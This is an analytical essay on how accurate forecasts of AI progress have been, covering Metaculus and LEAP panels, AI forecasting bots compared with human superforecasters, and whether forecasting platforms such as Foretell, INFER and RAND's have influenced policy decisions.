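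The subdomain probably belonged to Metaculus AI, but Prieto dates the questions to late 2019 and early 2020, months after the platform's last prize round and last scheduled workshop. Either the organisers kept adding questions after the prizes stopped, or Metaculus reused the subdomain for a new series. In both cases, the good scores are little evidence that the comment prizes or Sunday workshops improved the forecasts.

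These results also don't show that a small invited group beats an open tournament with prizes. The two groups answered different questions, and if the ranges on the subdomain were about three times as wide, that would be enough to produce the gap. The subdomain's questions may also have been easier because they were about the nearer future. The median time horizon was 77 days for Metaculus' yes/no AI questions that had resolved by mid-2021, some of which were from the subdomain, while the tournament's shortest round had a horizon of six months.

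The sample is also small, although luck alone is not an entirely convincing explanation for the gap of 1.07. If scores on the subdomain varied as much as those in the tournament, the average of 11 independent questions would have a standard error of about 0.37. But AI questions are rarely independent. If the 11 questions contained only as much information as five independent ones, the standard error would be about 0.55. Giving both groups the same questions at the same time would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have done so.

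### Other studies of resolved questions

A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions, cited by Prieto, found weak signs that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. On 41 questions about whether something would happen by a deadline, the forecasts implied that about 17 of the events would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the forecasts implied only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer. That chance rises to 25% using the crowd's 25th-percentile forecast instead of its median, so a modest bias would be enough to explain the result.

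The same analysis had stronger evidence of overconfidence. On 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than forecast on half and slower on the other half, but only two results fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have. If the questions were independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%. Some of the surprises had little to do with what AI could do. On one question, nobody seemed to have tried to improve on the existing result. On another, a team met the technical target but didn't submit its work to a journal, as the criteria required. A third question was affected by Bitcoin mining, which drove up the price of graphics chips.

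Questions that ask for a date are harder to interpret. Six of the seven that had resolved did so earlier than forecast, but 34 others were still open. The questions that resolve in the first few years are bound to be mostly those where the event came early, so counting only these would make almost any group of forecasters appear to have underestimated AI progress.

In March 2023, another analysis found that Metaculus had a worse Brier score on a sample of AI questions than on its questions in general. Metaculus responded by analyzing all 152 of its resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes/no and 88 numerical. Its forecasts were significantly better than chance on both types and marginally better than the smaller sample had suggested, but still worse than the site's average.

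The tournament questions also ran on Hypermind, but Prieto left those forecasts out. The main evidence from Hypermind is Steinhardt's contest, in which paid professional superforecasters made benchmark forecasts that were too low two years in a row. Metaculus forecasts of benchmarks were also too low. But the contest covered only benchmarks, so it can't show whether the same people would have been too optimistic about the spread of AI through the economy.

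### LEAP's forecasts and the events of 2026

LEAP's panellists made their first forecasts in the summer of 2025, and most of the deadlines are still years away. Some of the forecasts already look too low.

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. These forecasts were for Tiers 1 to 3, the easier parts of the benchmark. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part.

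The comparison isn't exact, and the test has changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some errors may have lowered scores on the old version, since a model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. Even so, a model that solves 98% of the hardest problems would be very unlikely to score below 75% on the easier ones, so the experts' forecast for 2030 was probably about four years too slow.

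Forecasts over a shorter period were very accurate. In Epoch AI's survey about 2025, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was within a percentage point of the result. The forecasters were different, so the shorter period may not fully explain the better accuracy. But predicting the next few months is much easier than predicting how a trend will change over five years.

LEAP has also asked about time horizons, a measure developed by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In Wave 8, panellists forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three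 days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

The panel's forecasts were close to what the older trend implied. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, 1.5 hours on April 20 would grow to about 3.7 hours by the end of the year.

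Progress has since been faster than that. METR updated its measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence on recent public models. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give a success rate for the week-long tasks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with LEAP's forecasts, which are for 80% success.

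If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months after May 8, a rough extrapolation puts it past eight hours in early October 2026 and at about 14 hours by the end of the year. LEAP's median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028.

Time horizons are uncertain measurements, especially for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value behind the result of 3 hours and 6 minutes could therefore be anything from about 80 minutes to 7 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. LEAP's panellists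 were forecasting METR's published figure, so these errors don't excuse a forecast that was too low. They matter more to a policymaker who wants to know what AI can actually do.

People close to the measurements have also underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits forecasts for 2026 that its author, who now works at METR, published on January 14. About a month later, the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

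LEAP's broadest forecast also looks worse now than when it was made. In 2025 the average expert gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario for 2030, in which AI would plateau close to its 2025 abilities, and 23% to a "rapid" one. The plateau now looks very unlikely, but the question remains open until 2030, when the panellists' choice of scenario will determine the official answer. The rapid scenario hasn't come true yet either, so the panel's errors don't show that the heads of AI companies were right to predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

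### What can one solved problem show?

LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that the Millennium Prize question would resolve Yes by 2040. In November 2026, two months after the Navier-Stokes result, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, another problem on the list. The Clay Institute's rules still delay an official Yes, but the question now seems close to certain to resolve Yes by 2040.

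If it resolves Yes, the 60% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A single Yes wouldn't show that 60% was wrong, because events with a 60% chance happen more often than not. A reader might think it equally likely that LEAP's panel is well calibrated or that it is too cautious, with events it gives 60% happening 90% of the time. For that reader, one Yes would multiply the odds that the panel is too cautious by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, raising the probability from 50% to 60%. Ten independent Yeses on 60% forecasts would raise it to 98%.

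The date of the first solution is more informative than the fact that one was found. The median expert gave only a 20% chance by 2030. If the chance was the same every year, that implies about a 5% chance of a solution in the first 15 months, or about 8% if the panellists had allowed for Clay's two-year wait. A forecaster who had given 40% for those 15 months would have done far better, and would now deserve more trust on similar questions. The second solution strengthens the case, but less than an independent test would, because both presumably depended on the same recent advances in AI.

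There is also a selection effect, since a surprising outcome drew attention to this forecast. If a panel answers 100 independent questions and each has a 5% chance of a surprise this large, about five surprises will happen even if every forecast gave the right probabilities. A fair assessment would have to include the questions on which nothing surprising happened.

Announced solutions are also poor evidence of how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call them "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody discloses all the problems on which AI failed. They tested five AI systems on the same 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

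This doesn't conflict with the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, which took 10,000 agents. The answer to LEAP's question depends on the most successful attempt by anyone at any of the remaining problems, however much it costs. A funder deciding whether to replace a mathematics grant with a subscription to an AI model would care more about the 3%.

### Do the errors lean towards slow progress?

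Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. Metaculus' forecasters did so in the tournament, and Hypermind's did in Steinhardt's contest. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters made the same error in the persuasion tournament, and LEAP's panel has now made it on FrontierMath. The accurate survey about 2025 is an exception. These cases overlap in time, so they aren't all independent failures. But forecasters have repeated the error after several chances to learn from it, so bad luck is a less convincing explanation.

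The errors on other kinds of question weren't in the same direction. Metaculus forecasters overestimated computing power and the number of papers, and in the 2021 analysis fewer AI developments happened than they had expected. Adding a fixed amount to every forecast of AI progress would have made many of these forecasts worse.

The kind of question that suits a forecasting platform may explain part of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so developers can train a model by having it attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding correct answers. Question writers also look for outcomes that are easy to check, so platforms ask many questions about the areas where AI is likely to improve fastest. Their record could therefore exaggerate how much people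 underestimate AI in general.

METR's recent results on harder-to-check work fit this explanation. Faisal describes a task in which models had to design a test of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. Human staff judged none of the designs good enough, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. Faisal also reports a calculation by the author Ramez Naam from data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published about real work. At 80% success, the time horizons were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives estimates 33 and 41 times as high, or roughly 5 and 11 hours. LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 are well above the figures from real work and well below the extrapolated ones.

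Many of LEAP's forecasts are about AI's effects outside benchmarks. The median expert expects that by 2030 AI will use 7% of US electricity (up from about 1%), assist with 18% of work hours (up from about 4%), and provide daily companionship or emotional support to 15% of adults (up from 6% in 2025). These outcomes depend on power stations, employers and people's habits as well as on the models. The panel's error on FrontierMath is a reason to expect faster technical progress than it predicted, but only weak evidence that these numbers are too low.

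## Can AI forecasters replace the human participants?

The best AI forecasters are now almost as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions about public events, and they cost a small fraction as much. An AI forecaster is a language model combined with software that finds information for it and turns its answers into a final probability. Platforms often call these systems bots.

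### From question to probability

Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots to compare models. Each bot searches the internet for news about a question and puts the results and the resolution criteria into a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt tells the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve either way. The model then gives a probability. The software repeats this five times and combines the answers.

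More elaborate systems add steps. Cassi, one of the most accurate, generates sub-questions and searches for information on each. For a question about whether OpenAI will file to go public by March, the sub-questions might be whether it has hired banks and how long other companies took to file after hiring them. Cassi then removes old or irrelevant results and gets forecasts from several models. Another model uses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

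Many builders then correct the forecasts using the bot's past record. One method, called Platt scaling, replaces a forecast p with p′, where

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)).

The builder chooses a and b to fit questions that have already resolved. If a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%, which would help a bot that has been too cautious. When Metaculus (2026) tried this kind of adjustment on its bots' yes/no forecasts, their Brier scores improved by 0.016 on average. Some builders also cap their bots' forecasts, because a bot that mistakes an open question for a resolved one may submit nearly 100%.

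Metaculus estimates that this extra software is worth about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for other bots.

### Why old questions make poor tests

The quickest way to test a bot is backtesting, which means giving it questions that have already resolved. But the answers may be in the model's training data, and telling the model to ignore what it learned doesn't work well. Search results can also leak the answers, since a web page with an old date may include later updates.

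Even a few leaks can change the result of a close comparison. Metaculus describes a backtest in which an AI had a Brier score of 0.108 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111. If the AI was only as good as the superforecasters, leaks that gave it perfect scores on 3% of the questions would be enough to explain its lead. The developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and a bot may read many results for each question.

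Live tests avoid this because nobody knows the answers yet. But the organisers have to wait for the outcomes, so most live tests use questions that resolve within a few months.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's live test, uses "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

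*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives more recent scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for standard language models. Someone who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would score 68.9.

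The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty with a statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable over time. A small error in that adjustment could easily produce a gap of 0.1 points in either direction. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

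The market questions have another problem, because the bots can see the market's price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 11 had beaten the price after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Copying the price is a sensible way to score well, but it doesn't help an AI safety organisation whose question has no market.

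### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs contests in which bots and people forecast the same questions at the same time. Open Philanthropy supported these contests with a grant of $532,400. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten of the site's Pro forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using the other questions, so that luck on the shared 99 couldn't affect the choice. It then compared those bots' combined forecasts with the Pros' combined forecasts on the shared questions.

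The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. If a question resolves Yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), so a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, brings the series up to date:

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
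|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The spring difference wasn't significant, but the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros could still have had a modest advantage.

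Individual bots are weaker than small teams of bots. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pros' combined forecast, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, four Pros finished ahead of every bot. Adding bots helps only up to a point, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. An organisation would therefore do better to combine a few good AI forecasters than to use one or average hundreds.

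### The Metaculus Cups of 2026

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on about 50 questions a season. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and an AI built by the company Preseen came third. In July, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives interim standings from August 20, when a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, the best person had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup ends on January 1, 2027.

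Places in the Cup are only a rough guide to accuracy because forecasters earn nothing for questions they skip. This gives bots an advantage over busy people, because bots can easily answer every question. A simple Metaculus bot finished 33rd out of 1,130 in spring, but only 54 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those.

### Eight dollars and five minutes

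Alexander paid the company FutureSearch $8 to forecast whether Americans would get half as many respiratory infections by 2040. After five minutes, its AI gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. Preseen's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any of the forecasts is right.

Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. For $10,000, an organisation could buy 1,250 AI forecasts at $8 each. The saving is smaller compared with a standing panel such as LEAP, which pays superforecasters $83 for a survey of five or six questions, or about $15 per person per question. LEAP's 60 superforecasters together cost about $900 per question, more than 100 times as much as an AI forecast.

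The most successful bots in Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament cost even less, about $1.40 per question. These prices exclude the time a researcher spends deciding exactly what to ask, which was also a large part of the cost in the 2019 design.

### Asking hundreds of questions

An organisation that used to ask ten questions could now ask 300. At $8 each, one round would cost $2,400, and monthly updates would cost $28,800 a year. Language models can draft most of the questions. But if staff spent five minutes reading each answer, every round would take 25 hours, so staff time would become the main limit.

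The software could therefore pick out forecasts that have moved by more than ten percentage points, or on which two AI systems disagree. Staff could then choose the ten that matter most to upcoming decisions and pay people to examine them carefully.

Metaculus suggests using many forecasts to simulate possible futures. Suppose an AI gives a 30% chance that a government will require licences for training large models. The software would generate 100 futures, about 30 of them with the licence requirement, and forecast further events in each. A policymaker could then explore what might follow, but an error in an early forecast would affect the later forecasts that depend on it.

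Many useful questions are about an organisation's own work, such as whether a research project will finish on time. Metaculus found no study of how well bots answer such questions using private documents. An organisation should therefore test bots on its own questions before relying on them, and decide which documents it is willing to share with an AI company.

### Who is still worth inviting?

Metaculus AI's organisers wanted a group of well-calibrated people who could research questions more cheaply than AI safety experts. An AI forecaster now does much of that job, so a platform has less reason to recruit another 50 people who would read the same public news. It has more reason to invite people who know things that aren't online, such as researchers at AI labs and officials working on new laws. They may not be allowed to share what they know, but they can still help by explaining that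 a question asks about the wrong thing.

Averaging human forecasts with an AI's can also improve accuracy if the people make different mistakes from the AI. Suppose an AI team's forecasts are typically off by 10 percentage points and a human group's by 12. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, a simple average of the two is typically off by about 8.9 points, which is better than the AI alone. If the correlation is 0.8, the average is off by about 10.4 points, slightly worse than the AI alone.

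Different bots may make many of the same errors. All ten of the top bots in a spring 2026 survey of builders from outside Metaculus used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version, and nine used GPT-5.4. People who use the same models for research may make some of the same mistakes, so platforms should ask them for a forecast before they see the AI's.

This would also keep some of the benefit of taking part. Harford compares relying on an AI forecast to having an AI write an essay. In both cases, the user gets the result but misses the thinking. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes that found forecasting tournaments tend to reduce political polarisation. A policy team that never makes its own forecasts may find it harder to notice when the AI's assumptions no longer hold.

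### Prizes and leaderboards

AI forecasters don't need prizes, fees or reminders, but their builders respond to prizes. A builder competing for a few top places has the same reasons to gamble as a human forecaster. An organisation that buys forecasts directly avoids this problem.

Bots can also make prizes less attractive to people. In the earlier example, three forecasters with 1,200, 600 and 300 points shared $1,000 in proportion to the squares of their scores. If a bot enters and also gets 1,200 points, the best person's prize falls from $762 to $432, and the second person's from $190 to $108. The third would be due only $27, below Metaculus' $50 minimum. (This ignores the bot's effect on the others' Peer scores.) Someone who owned several good bots could take even more of the pool.

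Organisers should probably give people and bots the same questions but separate prizes. A shared leaderboard without prize money would still show who was more accurate. Organisers should hide each group's forecasts from the other until the question closes, as Metaculus does in its contests between bots and Pros.

Organisers also have to prevent bots from gaining technical advantages over people. On a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, for example, a bot could raise its score by placing all its probability in hundreds of narrow spikes at whole numbers. People drawing a curve on the website couldn't do this. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

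### Good Judgment's case for combining people and AI

Good Judgment argues for "Superforecasters plus AI". It uses AI to write questions and reports but keeps people involved in all its work for clients. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Some of its objections are sound regardless. The superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The Good Judgment Project's experiments showed that teams improve individual accuracy. But Metaculus' Pros could discuss their forecasts, and they were still barely ahead of the bots in 2026. Even that contest scored only the forecasts in place when each question closed, so it didn't test how well either side follows events over months.

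Good Judgment also argues that AI systems rely too much on markets. It cites a Financial Times backtest in which an AI was only about as accurate as the market on US interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% for a time. The superforecasters were right, but the gain on one question is small, since a 92% forecast had a Brier score of 0.0064 and theirs had a score of zero.

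De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has an interest in AI forecasters succeeding, thinks an AI can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also reports that AI forecasters can't open some web pages, are sometimes overconfident, and miss connections that people would make. He thinks the open question is how much human supervision they still need.

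The evidence that AI improves human forecasts is stronger than the evidence that people improve AI forecasts. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved human accuracy by 24% to 28%. To justify paying people to supervise AI forecasts today, a platform would have to compare the AI's original forecasts with the versions people had corrected. If the corrections didn't improve the scores on a few hundred questions, the platform should spend the money elsewhere.

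### Do short-term records carry over to policy?

The questions in Metaculus' spring contest resolved between January and May 2026, and 67% of the yes/no questions in the wider bot tournament resolved No. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for those questions, but it could lead to badly wrong forecasts about the effects of a technology with no close precedent.

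Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. He kept supporting a movement working towards such a treaty because he doubted that the forecasters' track records covered questions like this. His doubt is reasonable, but he admitted it was awkward to reject the AI the first time it challenged his views.

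Policymakers also need to know how an action would change the outcome. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a dangerous year and a calm year are equally likely, and governments pass an AI safety law in 80% of dangerous years and 20% of calm ones. The chances of a serious accident are:

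| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous year | 30% | 40% |
| Calm year | 5% | 10% |

The law reduces the risk in both cases. But because governments mostly pass it in dangerous years, the overall chance of an accident is 25% with the law and only 16% without it. A policymaker who asked only for those two forecasts might conclude that the law causes accidents.

An AI could forecast each case separately, but ten yes/no background conditions would produce 1,024 cases, costing about $8,200 at $8 each. Nobody has shown that the forecasts would be accurate. The institute is testing the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game that is much more predictable than the real world. Researchers can check a forecast by returning to a saved position, changing one decision and seeing what happens.

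### When AI forecasts its own progress

Even the best forecasters find AI progress difficult to predict. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result in September. Todd (2026) reviewed the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

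An AI forecaster may have another disadvantage, because its training data ends before the newest AI systems are released. Search can fill some of the gap, but a system with outdated assumptions about what AI can do may treat a correct report as an exaggeration. Its developer may also have a financial interest in the answer, because a forecast that AI will soon transform the economy could help the company raise money.

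Experts on AI are still worth inviting for these questions, even if bots replace many of the generalists. A platform could test how much the experts add by running the same AI forecaster twice on 50 questions about AI progress over the next six months, once with public information only and once with short notes from researchers. At $8 a forecast, the 100 forecasts would cost $800, plus the researchers' time.

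## Do the forecasts change what organisations and governments decide?

An accurate forecast changes a decision only if four other conditions hold. Someone with the power to decide, or an adviser they trust, has to want the answer. The question has to bear on a choice they face, and the answer has to arrive before they make it. The probability must also be able to fall on either side of the threshold at which their choice would change. If each condition holds 70% of the time and the conditions are independent, all four hold only about 24% of the time.

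### When 30% is different from 10%

Suppose a government agency can spend $3 million preparing hospitals for AI-assisted cyberattacks. If the attacks come within two years, the preparations will prevent $15 million of damage. Otherwise the money is wasted. The agency should prepare if the chance of attacks is above 3/15, or 20%. At 10%, the expected saving is $1.5 million, so it should wait. At 30%, the expected saving is $4.5 million, so it should prepare. A forecast that raised the agency's estimate from 10% to 30% would therefore change its decision.

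If the preparations cost $300,000 instead, the threshold falls to 2% and the agency should prepare at either probability. The forecast is just as accurate as before, but it no longer changes the decision.

The agency can also work out in advance what a forecast is worth. Suppose it currently puts the probability at 10%, and expects a team of forecasters to say either 30% (a one-in-four chance) or about 3.3% (a three-in-four chance). With the $3 million programme, a 30% forecast would lead the agency to switch to preparing and gain $1.5 million. Since the chance of that forecast is one in four, forecasting is worth up to $375,000. With the $300,000 programme, it is worth nothing, because the agency would prepare even at 3.3%.

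A small change in the forecast can also cross the threshold, but the benefit is small. A rise from 19% to 21% would lead the agency to spend the $3 million, for an expected gain of $150,000. This is one reason to doubt the value of ever more precise forecasts. In a reply to a 2026 essay, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a superforecaster at Founders Pledge, an organisation that makes charitable grants, said they knew of no important institution that could usefully respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%.

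Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adopted a similar standard when it invited applications for AI forecasting tools. Its *Request for Proposals* says forecasts should guide action, and that a rise in an election candidate's chances from 45% to 60% has no clear policy implications for most people. The funder expected conditional forecasts, such as emissions under a particular carbon tax, to be more useful.

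### Foretell's way of breaking up big questions

In June 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, introduced a pilot forecasting platform called Foretell. According to CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020), its aim was to connect forecasts of near-term events with the larger questions that matter most to policymakers. By October, about 1,000 people had registered, mostly graduate students in relevant fields.

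The intended audience was people who make US policy on technology and security. They might want to know what US-China relations and the AI industry would look like in 2025, which nobody can score as it stands. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, explain how Foretell broke the question up. They started with three scenarios:

- Tension with China rises while the AI industry booms.
- Tension falls while the industry booms.
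- Tension rises, the economy deteriorates, and the AI industry depends more on defence money.

For each scenario, the team listed trends that would precede it, such as rising tension, and chose measures for each trend. The crowd forecast these measures, and the team compared the forecasts with a projection from past data. For example, the crowd expected US-China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. The team divided this gap by the projection's confidence interval of $156 billion to get a "trend departure" of 0.9. This makes a break in a steady trend count for more than an equal change in an erratic one.

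The other three measures of tension were visas for Chinese people with exceptional abilities (1.1), unfavourable American opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0). The average of all four was about 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and airspace a tenth would raise it to 0.8. The team didn't calculate a score for each scenario, because that would have magnified errors in the choice and weighting of measures. It tentatively concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were more likely.

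These measures can also move for other reasons. A pandemic reduces trade and travel whether or not relations between two governments are worsening. The largest departure in the exercise, 5.2, was for remote software jobs. The average is therefore more useful as a prompt to look closer than as a measure of tension. Page and colleagues proposed a similar use for Foretell, as a warning system. Two officials who disagree about which scenario is coming may still agree about what to do if a given one arrives, so they could watch the same numbers and reconsider policy when they moved.

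CSET then tried the method on a real disagreement about the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. It interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers, and split them into those who expected the relationship to improve over five years and those who didn't. Nearly 400 forecasters made more than 2,700 forecasts on the measurable parts of the question. The two expert groups' forecasts differed significantly on three measures: public confidence in the military, big technology companies' revenue, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. The crowd forecasters agreed with the pessimists on all three.

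Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger US technology industry would improve the relationship, and none of the pessimists did. The two camps could therefore accept the same forecast of the industry's strength and still disagree about what effect that would have. With only 17 people and many comparisons, some of the differences between the camps may have been due to chance. CSET described the study as a proof of concept and acknowledged that crowd forecasting wasn't yet a regular part of policymaking.

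### INFER, RAND and the end of the platform

In September 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of about $8 million to the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security for two forecasting platforms (Open Philanthropy, *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*). The laboratory and the software company Cultivate Labs started INFER, the successor to Foretell, in 2022. INFER had a public site, and there were plans to expand it to classified government sites, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024).

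INFER worked with its government audience more directly than Foretell had. Its staff held workshops with experts from inside and outside US intelligence and defence agencies to break down issues such as Iran's nuclear capabilities and possible disruptions to semiconductor supplies. They also gave analysts reports on the warning signs. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes a partnership with Cosmic Bazaar, the UK government's forecasting programme, and a cohort of 85 "Pro Forecasters" from 26 countries, who received a monthly fee for ten hours of forecasting.

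There is good evidence that people in government read and argued about INFER's forecasts, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a policy. INFER put several questions about AI and misinformation both to its own forecasters and to people attending the Phoenix Challenge, a seminar for senior officials and policy experts that the Department of Defense funds. The two groups gave strikingly different forecasts of AI's immediate risks, which led to further discussion at the event.

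RAND, a large US policy research organisation, took over the platform in February 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative's report, *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), describes how the forecasts were used that year but doesn't name any decision they changed. One team was studying whether China could make its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips and are a target of US export controls. The team compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts, and one of the researchers expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". A US government client also received forecasts about security risks around the world, including China's AI technology. RAND hired six of the best forecasters to work directly with its analysts, which may have been the most promising change because the forecasters could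 ask what the analysts were trying to decide.

The programme has ended, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site is a read-only archive of 409 questions and 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people.

Interest in using forecasts in intelligence work has continued since the platform closed. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* urged the office that oversees US intelligence to resume its work on crowd forecasting, and warned that any programme would need to account for incentives within and between agencies. An analyst whose superiors dislike a forecast may have little reason to pass it on. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend adding forecasting to the methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning, rather than replacing them.

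### Who asked, who read and who acted

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* notes that Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts for the Forecasting AI Progress tournament in 2019. Open Philanthropy published a detailed analysis of their accuracy in 2023, after many of the questions had resolved. There doesn't seem to be any public account of a grant that it made, refused or resized because of the forecasts. The list of questions it commissioned from Arb Research was more relevant to its own decisions, but those questions would have to be answered before they could affect a grant.

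Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) tournament opened in December 2023 to support research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and to inform US policy through that research. The case for export controls depends partly on how soon China could make advanced chips itself, so the topic was well chosen. The tournament has 27 questions, no prize money and a closing date in 2033. To affect policy, the forecasts would have had to influence the institute's researchers, whose papers would then have had to persuade officials to change the rules. There seems to be no public evidence that the forecasts changed the institute's recommendations, let alone the export controls.

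The Czech project Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL), run by Czech Priorities with Metaculus, produced 16 reports for public institutions that had agreed to take part. The organisers say in *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* that a handful of these partners had already acted on the information or judgement they received. That is more than most projects report, but it is the organisers' own account, and the partners may have acted the same way without the reports.

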